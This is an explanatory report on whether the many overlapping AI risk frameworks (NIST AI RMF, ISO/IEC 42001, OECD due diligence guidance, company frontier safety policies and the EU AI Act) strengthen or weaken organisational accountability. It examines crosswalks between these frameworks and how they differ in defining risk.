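# Do Many Overlapping AI Risk Frameworks Weaken or Strengthen Accountability?

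## What the frameworks are and what accountability requires

An AI risk management framework is a published document that sets out how an organisation should find, weigh and reduce the harm its AI systems might do. Governments, standards bodies, international organisations and AI companies all write them. Some offer broad principles, while others list dozens of specific controls. Nearly all are voluntary, so an organisation that builds or uses AI may follow one, several or none. The word "framework" covers guidance, standards, principles and company policies, but not laws, which bind an organisation whether or not it has chosen them.

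People disagree about whether having many overlapping AI risk frameworks helps or harms accountability. A company that can choose which framework to follow may choose a lenient one. But each additional framework also gives people outside the company another basis for asking it difficult questions. Which effect is larger depends on what the frameworks contain and what it takes to hold an organisation to account.

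### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that works on measurement and technical standards. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed it to write an AI framework. NIST developed the *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) over 18 months with contributions from more than 240 companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies, and released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) offers it to organisations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI.

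The core of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework consists of four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", a hospital that buys an AI diagnostic tool would write down where it will use the tool and whom a wrong answer could hurt. Under "measure", it would test how often the tool errs, and for which patients. Under "manage", it would decide what to do about the errors, which might mean withdrawing the tool. "Govern" covers the policies and responsibilities behind the other three functions and applies at every stage. Each function divides into categories and subcategories, but NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist".

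NIST sets no pass mark for the AI RMF and certifies nobody against it, so an organisation can adopt it thoroughly or in name only without formally failing. Still, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Vinod Dhiman, 2026), a comparison of the NIST, ISO and EU texts, notes that US agencies and government buyers increasingly treat the framework as an expected baseline.

The framework is also changing. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which by Dhiman's count covers twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions. In April 2026, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview, it released a concept note for another profile, for operators of critical infrastructure. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST is still revising the base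 document, so organisations continue to cite version 1.0. NIST has also retitled its general page on AI *Super intelligence*, though the version of 30 September 2026 still lists the framework under its old name.

### ISO/IEC 42001

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish technical standards that national standards bodies help draft. In December 2023 they issued ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*. This management system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how safe a given product is. Any organisation that provides or uses products or services with AI in them can apply it.

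The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 and follow the same cycle as ISO's other management standards. An organisation first decides which of its activities the system will cover (clause 4). Its top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities (clause 5). Staff then assess the risks and, separately, the effects on individuals and societies, and plan how to treat them (clause 6). Clause 7 covers resources, skills and records, and clause 8 covers carrying out the plans. The organisation then conducts internal audits and a management review (clause 9) and corrects any problems found (clause 10).

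An annex adds 38 controls under nine objectives. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a policy, a device or a routine check. The organisation need not adopt all 38. It draws up a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it considers necessary and explains why it included some and left out others, and it may add controls of its own. Two companies can therefore both conform to ISO/IEC 42001 with rather different safeguards. Their management systems can also differ in scope. If a system covers only part of a larger company, "the organisation" in the standard means only that part.

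Unlike the AI RMF, this standard offers certification by an accredited outside body, which audits an organisation to check that it conforms. Dhiman explains that certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit every year. Certification is voluntary, though a customer can require it in a contract. In May 2026 Slovenia's standards body, SIST, published the text as a European standard (*Information technology*, 2026). That alone does not make it a harmonised standard, which is one that the EU has formally cited and that gives those who meet it a presumption of compliance with the matching part of a law.

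### The OECD's principles and due diligence guidance

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. The principles describe what trustworthy AI should look like and give guidelines for government policy. They are much more general than the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001.

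For companies that wanted something more practical, the OECD (2026) produced its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which Freshfields, a law firm, dates to 19 February 2026. The guidance applies to AI a procedure that the OECD already recommends to multinational companies for all their business. It has six steps:

1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential harms.
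3. Stop, prevent or reduce them.
4. Track the results.
5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Provide remedies, or cooperate in providing them, where appropriate.

The OECD addresses three groups of companies: those that supply inputs such as data, computing power and capital; those that design, develop, deploy or operate AI systems; and those that only use them. The first group includes venture capital funds, and the last includes even a furniture maker that schedules its deliveries with AI.

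The guidance is voluntary, and the OECD cautions companies against treating it as a blueprint for legal compliance. Governments that follow the OECD's guidelines for multinationals maintain National Contact Points, offices that promote those guidelines and consider alleged violations of them. These offices can use the AI guidance when they do so, and the AI RMF has no equivalent to them. The OECD also presents its procedure as filling gaps in other frameworks on remedies and on consulting the people affected. OECD Watch's *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI*, a civil society response, expresses disappointment that the OECD did not spell out the many human and environmental risks of AI. The group had lobbied for stronger text for two years, but it welcomed the practical steps and thought they covered points that many parallel laws and standards miss.

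### Company policies and the EU's law

A frontier safety policy is an AI company's published set of rules for testing its most capable models and adding safeguards when those models become dangerous. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023; OpenAI followed later that year and Google DeepMind in 2024. The policies differ a good deal in what they promise, but they usually name capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability (such as helping someone build a biological weapon) at which the company commits to stronger protection. Unlike the other families of frameworks, these policies are addressed to the same organisation that issues them. The company writes the rules, applies them and can rewrite them, unless a law or contract limits its freedom to do so. Critics object to this arrangement. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026),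 a combative American policy proposal, argues that a handful of powerful developers write their own standards with almost no oversight, and calls instead for government hazard levels and independent examiners.

The EU's AI Act is a law, and it imposes binding duties that the voluntary frameworks lack. It bans a few uses of AI outright and places heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and credit scoring, with different obligations for the provider of a system and the company that deploys it. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but Dhiman traces how its timetable has slipped. Duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but amendments agreed in May 2026 postponed most of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety rules already cover. Until then, many of the systems that worry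 regulators most will operate under voluntary frameworks even in Europe, alongside older laws on matters such as data protection.

### How many there are

The number of AI risk frameworks depends on what qualifies as one. The most careful count comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* database. Its researchers screened more than 12,000 records and 90 additional suggestions from experts, and kept 47 documents that proposed a structured list or framework of measures against AI risk. They extracted 2,206 separate measures from these documents, an average of about 47 each. The documents date from 2018 to 2026, and about half appeared in 2025.

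The figure of 47 is on the low side because the researchers left out anything that dealt with only one industry, type of system or risk. It also counts proposals, and the database does not record which measures organisations have adopted or whether they work.

Counts of government activity are much larger. Dhiman reports that the OECD tracks well over a thousand national and international AI policy initiatives, most of them non-binding. An initiative may not be a risk framework, so this figure is better evidence of how active governments are than of how many frameworks a company could choose from. The OECD's Policy Navigator draws on more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Its entry on the *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) classes that framework as non-binding.

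New frameworks have continued to appear in 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, published a framework for its examiners to use when they evaluate a bank's AI. CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, reported that the White House had finalised in August a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had not made it public.

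The many frameworks resemble one another. OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* summarizes several of them as four common steps: define the scope, assess the risks, treat them, and govern the whole process. These similarities allow for crosswalks, which are tables that match the requirements of one framework to those of another.

### What it means to hold an organisation to account

The word "accountability" appears throughout these documents. The OECD wants each organisation involved with AI to be accountable for the proper functioning of its systems, according to its role and its ability to act. ISO/IEC suggest that an organisation that conforms to their standard can generate evidence of its accountability. NIST lists "accountable and transparent" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. None of these phrases specifies whom the organisation must answer to, or what happens if its answer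 is poor.

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, thought the concept of accountability had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", so he proposed a narrow definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum, or overseer, might be a regulator, a court, an auditor, a customer, an investor or the public.

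Bovens's definition does not count transparency or consultation alone as accountability, though both are often treated that way. A company that posts a long safety report on its website has informed the public, but no particular overseer has to read the report, question it or act on it. Consultation falls short because it happens before a decision, and accountability requires explaining conduct afterwards.

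Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some would require only reporting and debate. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment. The overseer need not impose a sanction every time, and the sanction need not be a fine. Bad publicity can count, and one body may expose the fault while another imposes the penalty, as when an ombudsman reports and a parliament acts. An auditor who can only refuse a certificate may therefore still matter a great deal if customers care about the certificate.

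The definition also leaves room for voluntary arrangements. Bovens allows that an actor may impose the obligation on itself, as in a voluntary audit, so the fact that most AI frameworks are voluntary does not rule them out as a means of accountability. Bovens was writing about public bodies, mainly in the EU, and applying the definition to companies requires some care because they can keep more information private. The OECD, for example, accepts commercial confidentiality as a legitimate limit on what a company discloses about its AI. Accountability still involves the same relationship, in which one party explains its conduct and another can judge the explanation and impose consequences.

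Four tests follow from this definition, and they apply to any framework or combination of frameworks:

1. Is it clear which organisation is responsible?
2. Do that organisation and its overseers know which standard applies, and what it contains?
3. Can an overseer judge the organisation's conduct against that standard?
4. Do consequences follow from the judgement, or could they?

The test about a known standard comes from a remark Bovens makes about courts, not from his list of elements. He considers courts the least ambiguous overseers because they work from detailed legal standards. A company must pass all the tests to be accountable. Even if its standard is famous, public and precise, the company is unaccountable if nothing happens when it falls short.

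### Why the number of frameworks could cut either way

Responsibility for an AI system is often spread over several organisations. For example, one company may collect the data, another train the model, a third build a product on it and a fourth use the product to sort job applications. Outsiders then struggle to work out who contributed what, a general difficulty that Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Several frameworks together might ease this problem by covering more of the organisations involved, since the OECD guidance addresses suppliers and investors whom a frontier safety policy does not cover. But they might equally make it worse, because each framework divides up the roles differently, and every company could point to one that assigns a disputed task to somebody else.

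An outsider can know the standard only if it has been published and the organisation has said which document it has committed itself to. Anyone can download the AI RMF for free. ISO and IEC hold the copyright in their standard and forbid posting it online without permission, and the White House testing framework was not available to the public at all. When there are many frameworks, an outsider who cannot see one can at least consult another and notice what a company's own policy leaves out. The risk is that a company claims to follow "leading frameworks" without saying which ones, which versions, or how much of each, so an outsider cannot tell what it has accepted.

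The frameworks differ in how well they help overseers judge conduct. An ISO auditor can find that an organisation broke a specific requirement, but a breach of the AI RMF is much harder to show because NIST designed it for organisations to apply in varying degrees. An overseer with several frameworks could use a precise one where another is vague. Different overseers might also catch problems the others miss. An auditor might find missing records, a bank examiner a faulty credit model, and a National Contact Point people who were harmed and had nowhere to complain. But Bovens also describes a problem of many eyes, in which overseers want different information, apply different criteria and are likely to reach different verdicts. A company might then pass one review, fail another and publicise only the pass.

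Finally, consequences depend on whether the organisation can abandon a framework. Each additional framework may bring its own penalty, such as a lost certificate, an adverse finding by a National Contact Point or a lost customer, so an organisation that escapes one penalty may still face another. But an organisation that finds a voluntary framework too demanding can replace it with a milder one. Doing so while still claiming the credit that the stricter framework would have earned is framework shopping. How easily an organisation can do this depends partly on whether its customers, investors and regulators can tell the two frameworks apart.

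## How crosswalks match NIST, ISO and OECD requirements

Few customers, investors or regulators will read several long documents side by side, so many rely on crosswalks to see how the frameworks differ. Ideally, a crosswalk would show a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 how much of the NIST framework it had already covered and what remained. The crosswalks now available for AI show much less.

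### How a crosswalk is made

In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477), Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out the mapping method NIST uses for its cybersecurity and privacy publications. They wrote the report for security specialists but expect the method to work for other subjects too.

The mapper first writes a short statement of who will use the crosswalk and why, which kinds of items it will compare, in which direction, and how thoroughly. The mapper then splits the AI RMF into its 72 subcategories and ISO/IEC 42001 into its numbered clauses and annex controls. Comparing NIST's four functions with ISO's seven main clauses instead would take only an afternoon, but few people would find the result useful.

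Next, the mapper pairs the items. Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording only the strongest direct links, because including every faint connection would make the crosswalk too cluttered to use. Finally, the mapper states how the items in each pair relate and gives a reason. IR 8477 offers five relations, taken from set theory. The last column of the table below follows from the definitions of these relations.

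| Relation of item A to item B | Meaning | If a company has met B, has it met A? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B have the same content | Yes |
| Subset | B contains everything in A, and more | Yes |
| Superset | A contains everything in B, and more | Only in part |
| Intersecting | A and B overlap, but each has content the other lacks | Only in part |
| None | A and B do not overlap | B tells us nothing about A |

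How two items relate can depend on whether the mapper compares their wording, their meaning, or the results of carrying them out. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of two nearly identical NIST items about managing digital identities, one of which refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The items only intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if both documents use the two words for the same people. The mapper therefore has to record the basis of the comparison as well as the relation.

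The report also describes a looser relation, "supports", for an item that helps to achieve another in whole or in part. A mapper can also specify whether the supporting item is one possible way of achieving the other, a necessary component of it, or something an organisation must do beforehand. An organisation that completes a necessary component may still have most of the other item left to do.

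Many crosswalks list pairs of items without the relation between them. Scarfone and colleagues consider this acceptable for pointing readers to further information, or when the mapper has little time. But a reader who sees only that A and B are related cannot answer the question in the last column of the table, because the items might be equivalent or one might be a small part of the other. The reader has to go back to both documents to find out, which is the work the crosswalk seemed to save. Adding the relations to a bare list takes an expert, although anyone can remove them from a detailed crosswalk.

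The problem gets worse when a crosswalk matches large blocks of requirements. The AI Verify Foundation (2024) matched Singapore's AI testing framework to ISO/IEC 42001 this way. One block matches seven ISO controls, from system requirements to event logs, with a long list of checks on reproducibility, safety, security, robustness and fairness. A reader cannot tell which of these checks, if any, relates to event logs.

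### The crosswalk from NIST to ISO

The most direct comparison of the AI RMF with ISO/IEC 42001 is a table on NIST's website. It lists at least one ISO item for each of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories but does not specify how any of the items relate to the subcategories.

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a page that lists a dozen such comparisons, names Microsoft, not NIST, as the table's provider and gives no date for it. NIST warns there that listing a crosswalk does not mean NIST endorses the other document, or that either document fully covers the other. Before posting a crosswalk, NIST staff check that it reflects the AI RMF accurately and is not an advertisement, and that the other document is free to use online. None of these conditions covers whether the crosswalk describes the other document accurately. It is unclear how ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO sells, met the condition about free access.

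Microsoft's table uses the final draft of the ISO standard, so readers should check its references against the published text. Its main clause numbers match the contents page that ISO/IEC published. Microsoft cites Annex B, which contains guidance on implementing the controls, while the controls themselves are in Annex A. The two annexes appear to use corresponding numbers. The AI Verify Foundation lists controls A.6.2.4, A.6.2.6 and A.6.2.8 under the same titles that Microsoft gives for B.6.2.4, B.6.2.6 and B.6.2.8.

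A few entries are wrong. Microsoft labels item B.2.2 "Customers" in one row and "AI policy" in others. It labels B.3.2 "Management review inputs" in one row, but that is the title of clause 9.3.2, and other rows use B.3.2 for AI roles and responsibilities. Readers cannot tell whether the number or the title is wrong. These errors are minor, but they remain on a government website that many companies consult. NIST's list shows that a crosswalk to a different ISO standard, also based on a final draft, was replaced by a revised version in August 2025. It shows no revision for ISO/IEC 42001.

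### An example: showing that a system is safe

Measure 2.6 is the AI RMF subcategory that deals most directly with safety. NIST asks organisations to evaluate their AI systems regularly for safety risks. A system planned for deployment should be "demonstrated to be safe", and its residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) should be within the organisation's tolerance. The system should also fail safely, particularly when operating beyond the limits of its knowledge. Safety metrics should reflect reliability and robustness, real-time monitoring, and response times to failures.

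Microsoft pairs this subcategory with four ISO items:

- recording of event logs (B.6.2.8)
- operation and monitoring (B.6.2.6)
- verification and validation (B.6.2.4)
- AI risk assessment (clause 8.2)

All four are relevant, but a company could do all of them and still not meet Measure 2.6. Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in chest scans, and has decided to tolerate missing 2 tumours in every 100. It tests the software thoroughly, finds that it misses 6, and rates the risk as serious in a written risk assessment. It then sets up careful monitoring, switches on the event logs and releases the product, even though the software misses three times as many tumours as the company's own limit allows.

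Or suppose the software meets the limit on ordinary scans but gives confident answers about images from an unfamiliar type of scanner, when it should refer them to a radiologist. The logs will record those answers and monitoring may eventually reveal the errors, but neither makes the software fail safely.

The mismatch arises because much of Measure 2.6 describes a result, while the four ISO items, judging by their titles, describe activities. In IR 8477's terms, each pair appears to intersect. Event logs, for example, help show whether a system is safe, but they also serve purposes unrelated to safety and cannot by themselves establish that the remaining risk is tolerable. Microsoft's table does not distinguish items that intersect from items that are equal.

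An ISO certificate is also limited evidence on Measure 2.6, because three of the four paired items correspond to annex controls, which a certified company may have left out. An outsider would need to see the company's statement of applicability to find out.

Some of the mismatch may come from the clauses Microsoft paired with Measure 2.6 rather than from the ISO standard itself. Companies usually decide how much risk to accept when they decide how to treat it, and the standard has two clauses on risk treatment, 6.1.3 and 8.3. Microsoft lists neither under Measure 2.6, though it lists 6.1.3 under several other subcategories.

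The AI RMF is also less demanding than the phrase "demonstrated to be safe" suggests. NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, so the company in the example could satisfy that part of Measure 2.6 by deciding that 6 missed tumours in 100 were acceptable. But it would have to acknowledge that number, at least internally, and an overseer who saw it could ask why the company chose it. Evidence that the company keeps logs would not prompt that question.

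### A second example: deciding whether to proceed

Under Manage 1.1, NIST asks an organisation to determine whether an AI system achieves its purposes and whether its development or deployment should go ahead. Microsoft pairs this with items on objectives for responsible use, processes for responsible use, intended use, processes for responsible design, and verification and validation (listed twice). It leaves out B.6.2.5, "AI system deployment", which seems the obvious match, though it lists that item under two other subcategories.

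A company could write down what a system is for, adopt good processes and run its tests without anyone ever deciding whether the system should be released. It might just release the system on a date the sales department had set months earlier. An overseer who wanted to hold someone responsible for the release would then find plenty of documents, but none showing who made the decision.

Another crosswalk places the decision under a different clause. The Secure Controls Framework, a private body, publishes a catalogue of security controls. Its table *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) compares that catalogue with ISO/IEC 42001, using the relation types from IR 8477. One control in the catalogue closely follows the wording of Manage 1.1. STRM matches this control to clause 5.1, on leadership and commitment, but classes the relation only as "intersects with". Microsoft does not mention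 clause 5.1 under Manage 1.1.

That is the usual result in this table, where 18 of the 19 entries for clause 5.1 are "intersects with", one is "subset of" and none is "equal". The Secure Controls Framework compares ISO's text with its own catalogue rather than with the AI RMF, so these figures can't be applied directly to the AI RMF. Still, they suggest that documents of this kind usually overlap only partly, and that readers should assume partial overlap when a table doesn't label the type of match, unless they have reason to think otherwise.

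Even when a crosswalk states how two requirements relate, the mapper has to judge what that relation is. In a note on clause 4.1, for example, the mappers complain that the clause mentions climate change to "push a political agenda". Scarfone and colleagues recommend that other experts review a sample of any new crosswalk because individual bias can affect the results.

### Comparisons with the OECD's documents

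The comparisons with the OECD are broader. NIST's *Crosswalk*, a two-page draft from January 2023, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI beside terms from the OECD's Recommendation on AI, the legal instrument that contains its AI Principles. Many of the matches are nearly word for word, such as "safe" with "safety" and "explainable and interpretable" with "explainability". Others are less exact. NIST matches "fair – with harmful bias managed" to the OECD's "human-centered values and fairness", although human-centred values seem to cover much more than bias.

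Because this table does not cover the actions in the AI RMF, it can show that the two organisations care about similar qualities, but not whether they ask companies to do similar things. It also predates the OECD's 2024 revision of its principles, and its column on the EU AI Act refers to a proposal that the EU has since changed and adopted.

The OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* (2023) concludes that all the frameworks it studied follow a "similar and sometimes functionally equivalent" process. They share the four steps that the OECD had already identified: define, assess, treat and govern. *OECD.AI work promoting interoperability of AI risk management frameworks* (Caira, 2023), a set of slides on the same project, adds that most of the differences are in the "govern" step.

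That qualification matters for accountability, because governing is how an organisation assigns responsibility and sets up internal oversight. Frameworks with the same method for assessing a risk may still differ on who is accountable for it. The finding also depends on how broadly the compared items are defined. Almost any sensible procedure for managing risk involves working out what might go wrong, judging how bad it would be and doing something about it. Two frameworks can share these steps and still differ on whether a company must show that its product is safe before releasing it.

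The OECD's 2026 due diligence guidance goes into more detail. Each of its six steps begins with a "roadmap" table that lists related provisions in other frameworks and laws, 18 of them for the first step. The OECD says the tables are meant to help companies that work in several countries, but cautions that they are "not an equivalency framework" because the scope and nature of the expectations may vary. The tables' entries for the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 are as follows.

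| OECD step | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Policies and management systems | Govern | Clauses 4–10; A.2, A.5.2 |
| 2. Identify and assess harms | Govern 1, 4; Map 1–5 | Clauses 6.1.1, 6.1.2, 6.1.4, 8.2, 8.4; A.5 |
| 3. Stop, prevent or reduce harms | Map 1; Manage 1–4 | Clauses 6.1.3, 8.3; A.5, A.7 |
| 4. Track results | Measure 1, 4 | Clauses 8.1, 9, 10; A.6.2.6, A.6.2.8, A.8.4 |
| 5. Communicate | Manage 4 | Clause 7.4; A.6.2.7, A.8.2, A.8.4, A.8.5 |
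| 6. Provide remedies | No entry | No entry |

The crosswalk lists Measure 2 under none of the steps, although this category contains Measure 2.6 and twelve other subcategories on testing for reliability, security, privacy, bias and other properties. Yet the OECD clearly drew on it. Its practical suggestions for step 4 include documenting test sets, metrics and details of testing tools, in almost the same words as NIST's Measure 2.1. The guidance is therefore closer to the AI RMF than the incomplete crosswalk shows.

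The table also shows why joining one crosswalk to another is risky. Under step 4, the OECD's entries put ISO's control on event logs (A.6.2.8) alongside NIST's Measure 1 and Measure 4. Microsoft pairs the equivalent item only with Measures 2.4, 2.6 and 3.2. A company that mapped ISO to the OECD and then to NIST would arrive at different requirements from one that used Microsoft's table directly. Scarfone and colleagues warn more generally that the way A supports B may differ from the way B supports C.

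The OECD compares frameworks more explicitly in its glossary than in its roadmap. In the glossary, it judges "monitoring" to be generally equivalent across frameworks but finds that definitions of "risk" differ. It also says that its own idea of due diligence is broader than most because it extends to a company's business relationships. These comparisons are much more useful than a pair of clause numbers, although they cover only a handful of terms.

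### The gaps the OECD identifies

The OECD claims to fill gaps in other frameworks on remediation and on engagement with the people affected, and the roadmap tables partly test that claim. The table for step 6 supports the claim about remediation. It lists seven related frameworks and laws, down from 18, and no longer includes the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or the EU AI Act. The OECD expects a company that has caused or contributed to harm to try to restore the victims to the position they would have been in without it. Depending on the case, this might involve compensation, medical care, an apology or shutting the system down.

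Some of the blanks are debatable, however. Under Measure 3.3, NIST asks for processes through which users and affected communities can report problems and appeal a system's outcomes. An appeal is only a partial remedy, since a person wrongly refused a loan might win one and still receive nothing for the months of delay, but the OECD does not list it. The Council of Europe's method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights is also absent from step 6, even though the OECD's entry for it under step 3 includes "Access to Remedies". A blank in a crosswalk does not prove that a framework has nothing on the subject, so it is a good reason to look at the framework again.

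On engagement, the two differ more in degree. The AI RMF repeatedly mentions affected communities, but under Measure 1.3 an organisation consults them "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", which leaves the organisation to judge whether it needs to. The OECD suggests that companies revise their policies with the active participation of workers and trade unions, and let stakeholders monitor how those policies are carried out. That role could allow people to begin acting as overseers, which consultation alone would not. The OECD's suggestions are also voluntary, and it has an obvious interest in presenting its guidance as filling a gap.

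### Differences that a crosswalk cannot remove

The problems so far might yield to better crosswalks, with correct clause numbers, smaller items and stated relations. Dhiman argues that some differences would survive even then. Crosswalks tend to imply that frameworks become more or less interchangeable once somebody has lined them up. In his view this is a mistake, because the documents differ in legal status and in what they govern. (He adds a third difference, in how they conceive of risk.)

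Only the EU AI Act is legally binding. Even if a clause in ISO/IEC 42001 had exactly the same wording as an article of the Act, breaking the clause might lose a company its certificate, while breaking the article might bring a fine. An auditor's finding that the company had met the clause would not bind a regulator enforcing the article. Dhiman calls it a "category error" to treat a voluntary certificate as evidence of compliance with the law, and warns that a company that does so may be liable. Legislation can make meeting a standard count as evidence of legal compliance, as the EU does with harmonised standards, but a crosswalk cannot.

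The documents also govern different things. According to Dhiman, the Act regulates particular AI systems, based on their intended purpose, and the companies that provide or deploy them. NIST organises its framework around managing risk over a system's life. ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's management system. A company might have one data quality policy that covers 30 AI systems. That policy could satisfy an auditor examining the organisation, but it would not establish that the data behind the company's recruitment tool were good enough. Someone would have to examine the tool itself. A single control may therefore correspond to several requirements that each need their own evidence.

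Dhiman gives the subject of the AI RMF as the risk-management function in one comparison and as the AI system and its context of use in another. The framework covers both, since Measure 2.6 is about an individual system and much of "govern" is about the organisation. This strengthens his broader argument, because the subject can change from one row of a crosswalk to the next without the reader being told. In Microsoft's row for Measure 2.6, the NIST item concerns one system that a company is about to deploy, while clause 8.2 belongs to a standard for running an organisation.

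The same reasoning applies to the OECD's guidance, which Dhiman does not compare in detail. The guidance covers a company's suppliers, customers and investments as well as its own activities, so a company could manage its own AI systems perfectly and still fall short of the guidance by ignoring abuses at the firm that labels its data.

### The case for using crosswalks anyway

Crosswalks can still be useful, and Dhiman himself recommends a version of them. The main practical argument for them is that they prevent duplicate work. Without one, a company's security team may pursue ISO certification while its engineers follow the AI RMF and its lawyers study the EU AI Act, each keeping a separate inventory of the same AI systems. Dhiman proposes a single register that links each control to the requirements it serves and the evidence for it. A bank could then test a credit-scoring model for bias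 once and use the results in its ISO audit, internal risk review and legal file. It would still record separately whether the law classed the model as high-risk, so that a favourable internal assessment could not replace the legal one.

The savings are plausible but unmeasured. The OECD expects frameworks that work together to reduce compliance and enforcement costs. Dhiman describes his scheme as conceptual and has not tested it over time in real organisations. He suggests that researchers compare companies that use a single register with those that run separate programmes, counting the duplicated controls and the gaps found under each approach.

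Crosswalks can also expose gaps, which matters more to overseers. Scarfone and colleagues say that crosswalks can show which parts of one standard another fails to address. They add that mapping often reveals vague wording and duplication in the documents, which their owners can fix in the next version. The OECD's blank entries under remediation are useful in this way, even if some of them are open to dispute. Microsoft's row for Measure 2.6 is also useful because it puts a requirement for demonstrated safety next to four activities. This allows a customer to notice that the seller of the tumour software has offered monitoring plans and event logs but has not disclosed how many tumours the software misses.

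## How the frameworks define risk differently

A crosswalk can pair the right clauses and still mislead if two frameworks define the same word differently. "Risk" is the most important example. Some differences listed in the OECD's glossary are only in name, while others change what a company has to do.

### Different names for the same step

Before an organisation can estimate a risk, it has to work out what the AI system is for and where it could do harm. NIST calls this step "map". ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk, calls it "scope". The OECD uses "identify" in its guidance for businesses and "define" in its work comparing AI frameworks. In that comparison, the OECD concludes that all four words generally refer to the same broad set of actions. A compliance officer who knows one of them can learn the others in a few minutes.

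The frameworks start this step in slightly different places. NIST starts with a particular AI system, including its purpose, software and data. The OECD starts its "identify" step with the whole business and asks where harm is most likely and most serious, so a bank might examine its lending before its chatbot. Anyone who reads both documents can see this difference, though, and a company that does the work twice loses only time.

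The glossary is less convincing on the later step of dealing with a risk, which NIST calls "manage" and the OECD calls "treat". The OECD considers NIST's actions generally consistent with its own, but notes that NIST's options include transferring or accepting a risk, whereas the OECD expects a company to stop, prevent or reduce the harm. A bank can transfer the cost of discrimination lawsuits to an insurer, but that does nothing for the customers it discriminates against. Whether "manage" and "treat" mean the same thing therefore depends on whether the company is dealing with a risk to itself or to other people.

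### What counts as a risk, and to whom

The main definitions are as follows. Those for the EU AI Act and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies come from the OECD's glossary.

| Document | Outcomes that count | Who or what they affect |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Good and bad | Individuals, groups, organisations, society, the environment |
| EU AI Act | Harm only, by probability and severity | Public interests and fundamental rights that EU law protects |
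| OECD guidelines | Harm only | People, society and the environment, including harm through business partners |

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI RMF, defines risk as the combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which can be positive, negative or both. ISO 31000 takes the same approach. In an early draft, NIST noted that some people consider only the likelihood of something bad happening, and said it intended to use a broader definition.

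The broader definition could hide harms if a company added good and bad outcomes together. Suppose a lender expects a new scoring model to approve thousands more people who will repay their loans, and to refuse a few hundred others unfairly. The total might look excellent even though the benefits and harms fall on different people. NIST defines negative risk separately, as a function of how bad the harm would be and how likely it is, and does not tell organisations to add the two together. But an outsider who reads only that a company rates its "overall risk" as low cannot tell whether the company has offset harms with benefits.

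The frameworks differ more deeply in whose interests the assessment protects. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, finds that existing international standards tend to focus on protecting the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act aims to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. For example, a lender that wrongly refuses a reliable borrower loses a little interest income, while the borrower may lose the chance to buy a home. This error would rank near the bottom of a risk register that records only the lender's losses.

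The criticism is not entirely fair to ISO/IEC 42001, which also requires an assessment of effects on individuals and societies. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards for the Act explains that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not align with the quality management system that the Act requires. The Commission therefore asked the European standards bodies to write a new standard, which suggests that the difference is more than one of vocabulary.

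Of the three definitions, only the OECD's includes harm that a company is merely linked to through a business relationship. If a lender buys data from a broker that collected it illegally, the broker's conduct is part of the lender's risk even if the scoring model works perfectly. The OECD calls for remedies only from companies that caused or contributed to the harm. It asks a company that is only linked to the harm to use whatever influence it has over its partner. NIST also discusses outside suppliers, but mostly as a source of problems in the AI system itself or in measuring its risks. A lender could carefully follow NIST's advice on third-party data and still give little thought to the people whose data the broker illegally collected.

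### High-risk systems, incidents and hazards

Under the EU AI Act, "high-risk" is a legal category that triggers duties on matters such as data quality, logging and human oversight. A system usually falls into this category because its intended purpose appears on a list or because it is a safety component of a regulated product.

The voluntary frameworks have no equivalent list. Dhiman explains that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the meaning of high or unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. NIST asks organisations to give most attention to the risks they judge highest in a given context. This is a sensible way to allocate staff, but it ranks an organisation's risks against each other rather than against a fixed standard. A company with no dangerous systems would still rank some risk highest, and one with ten might give top priority to only two.

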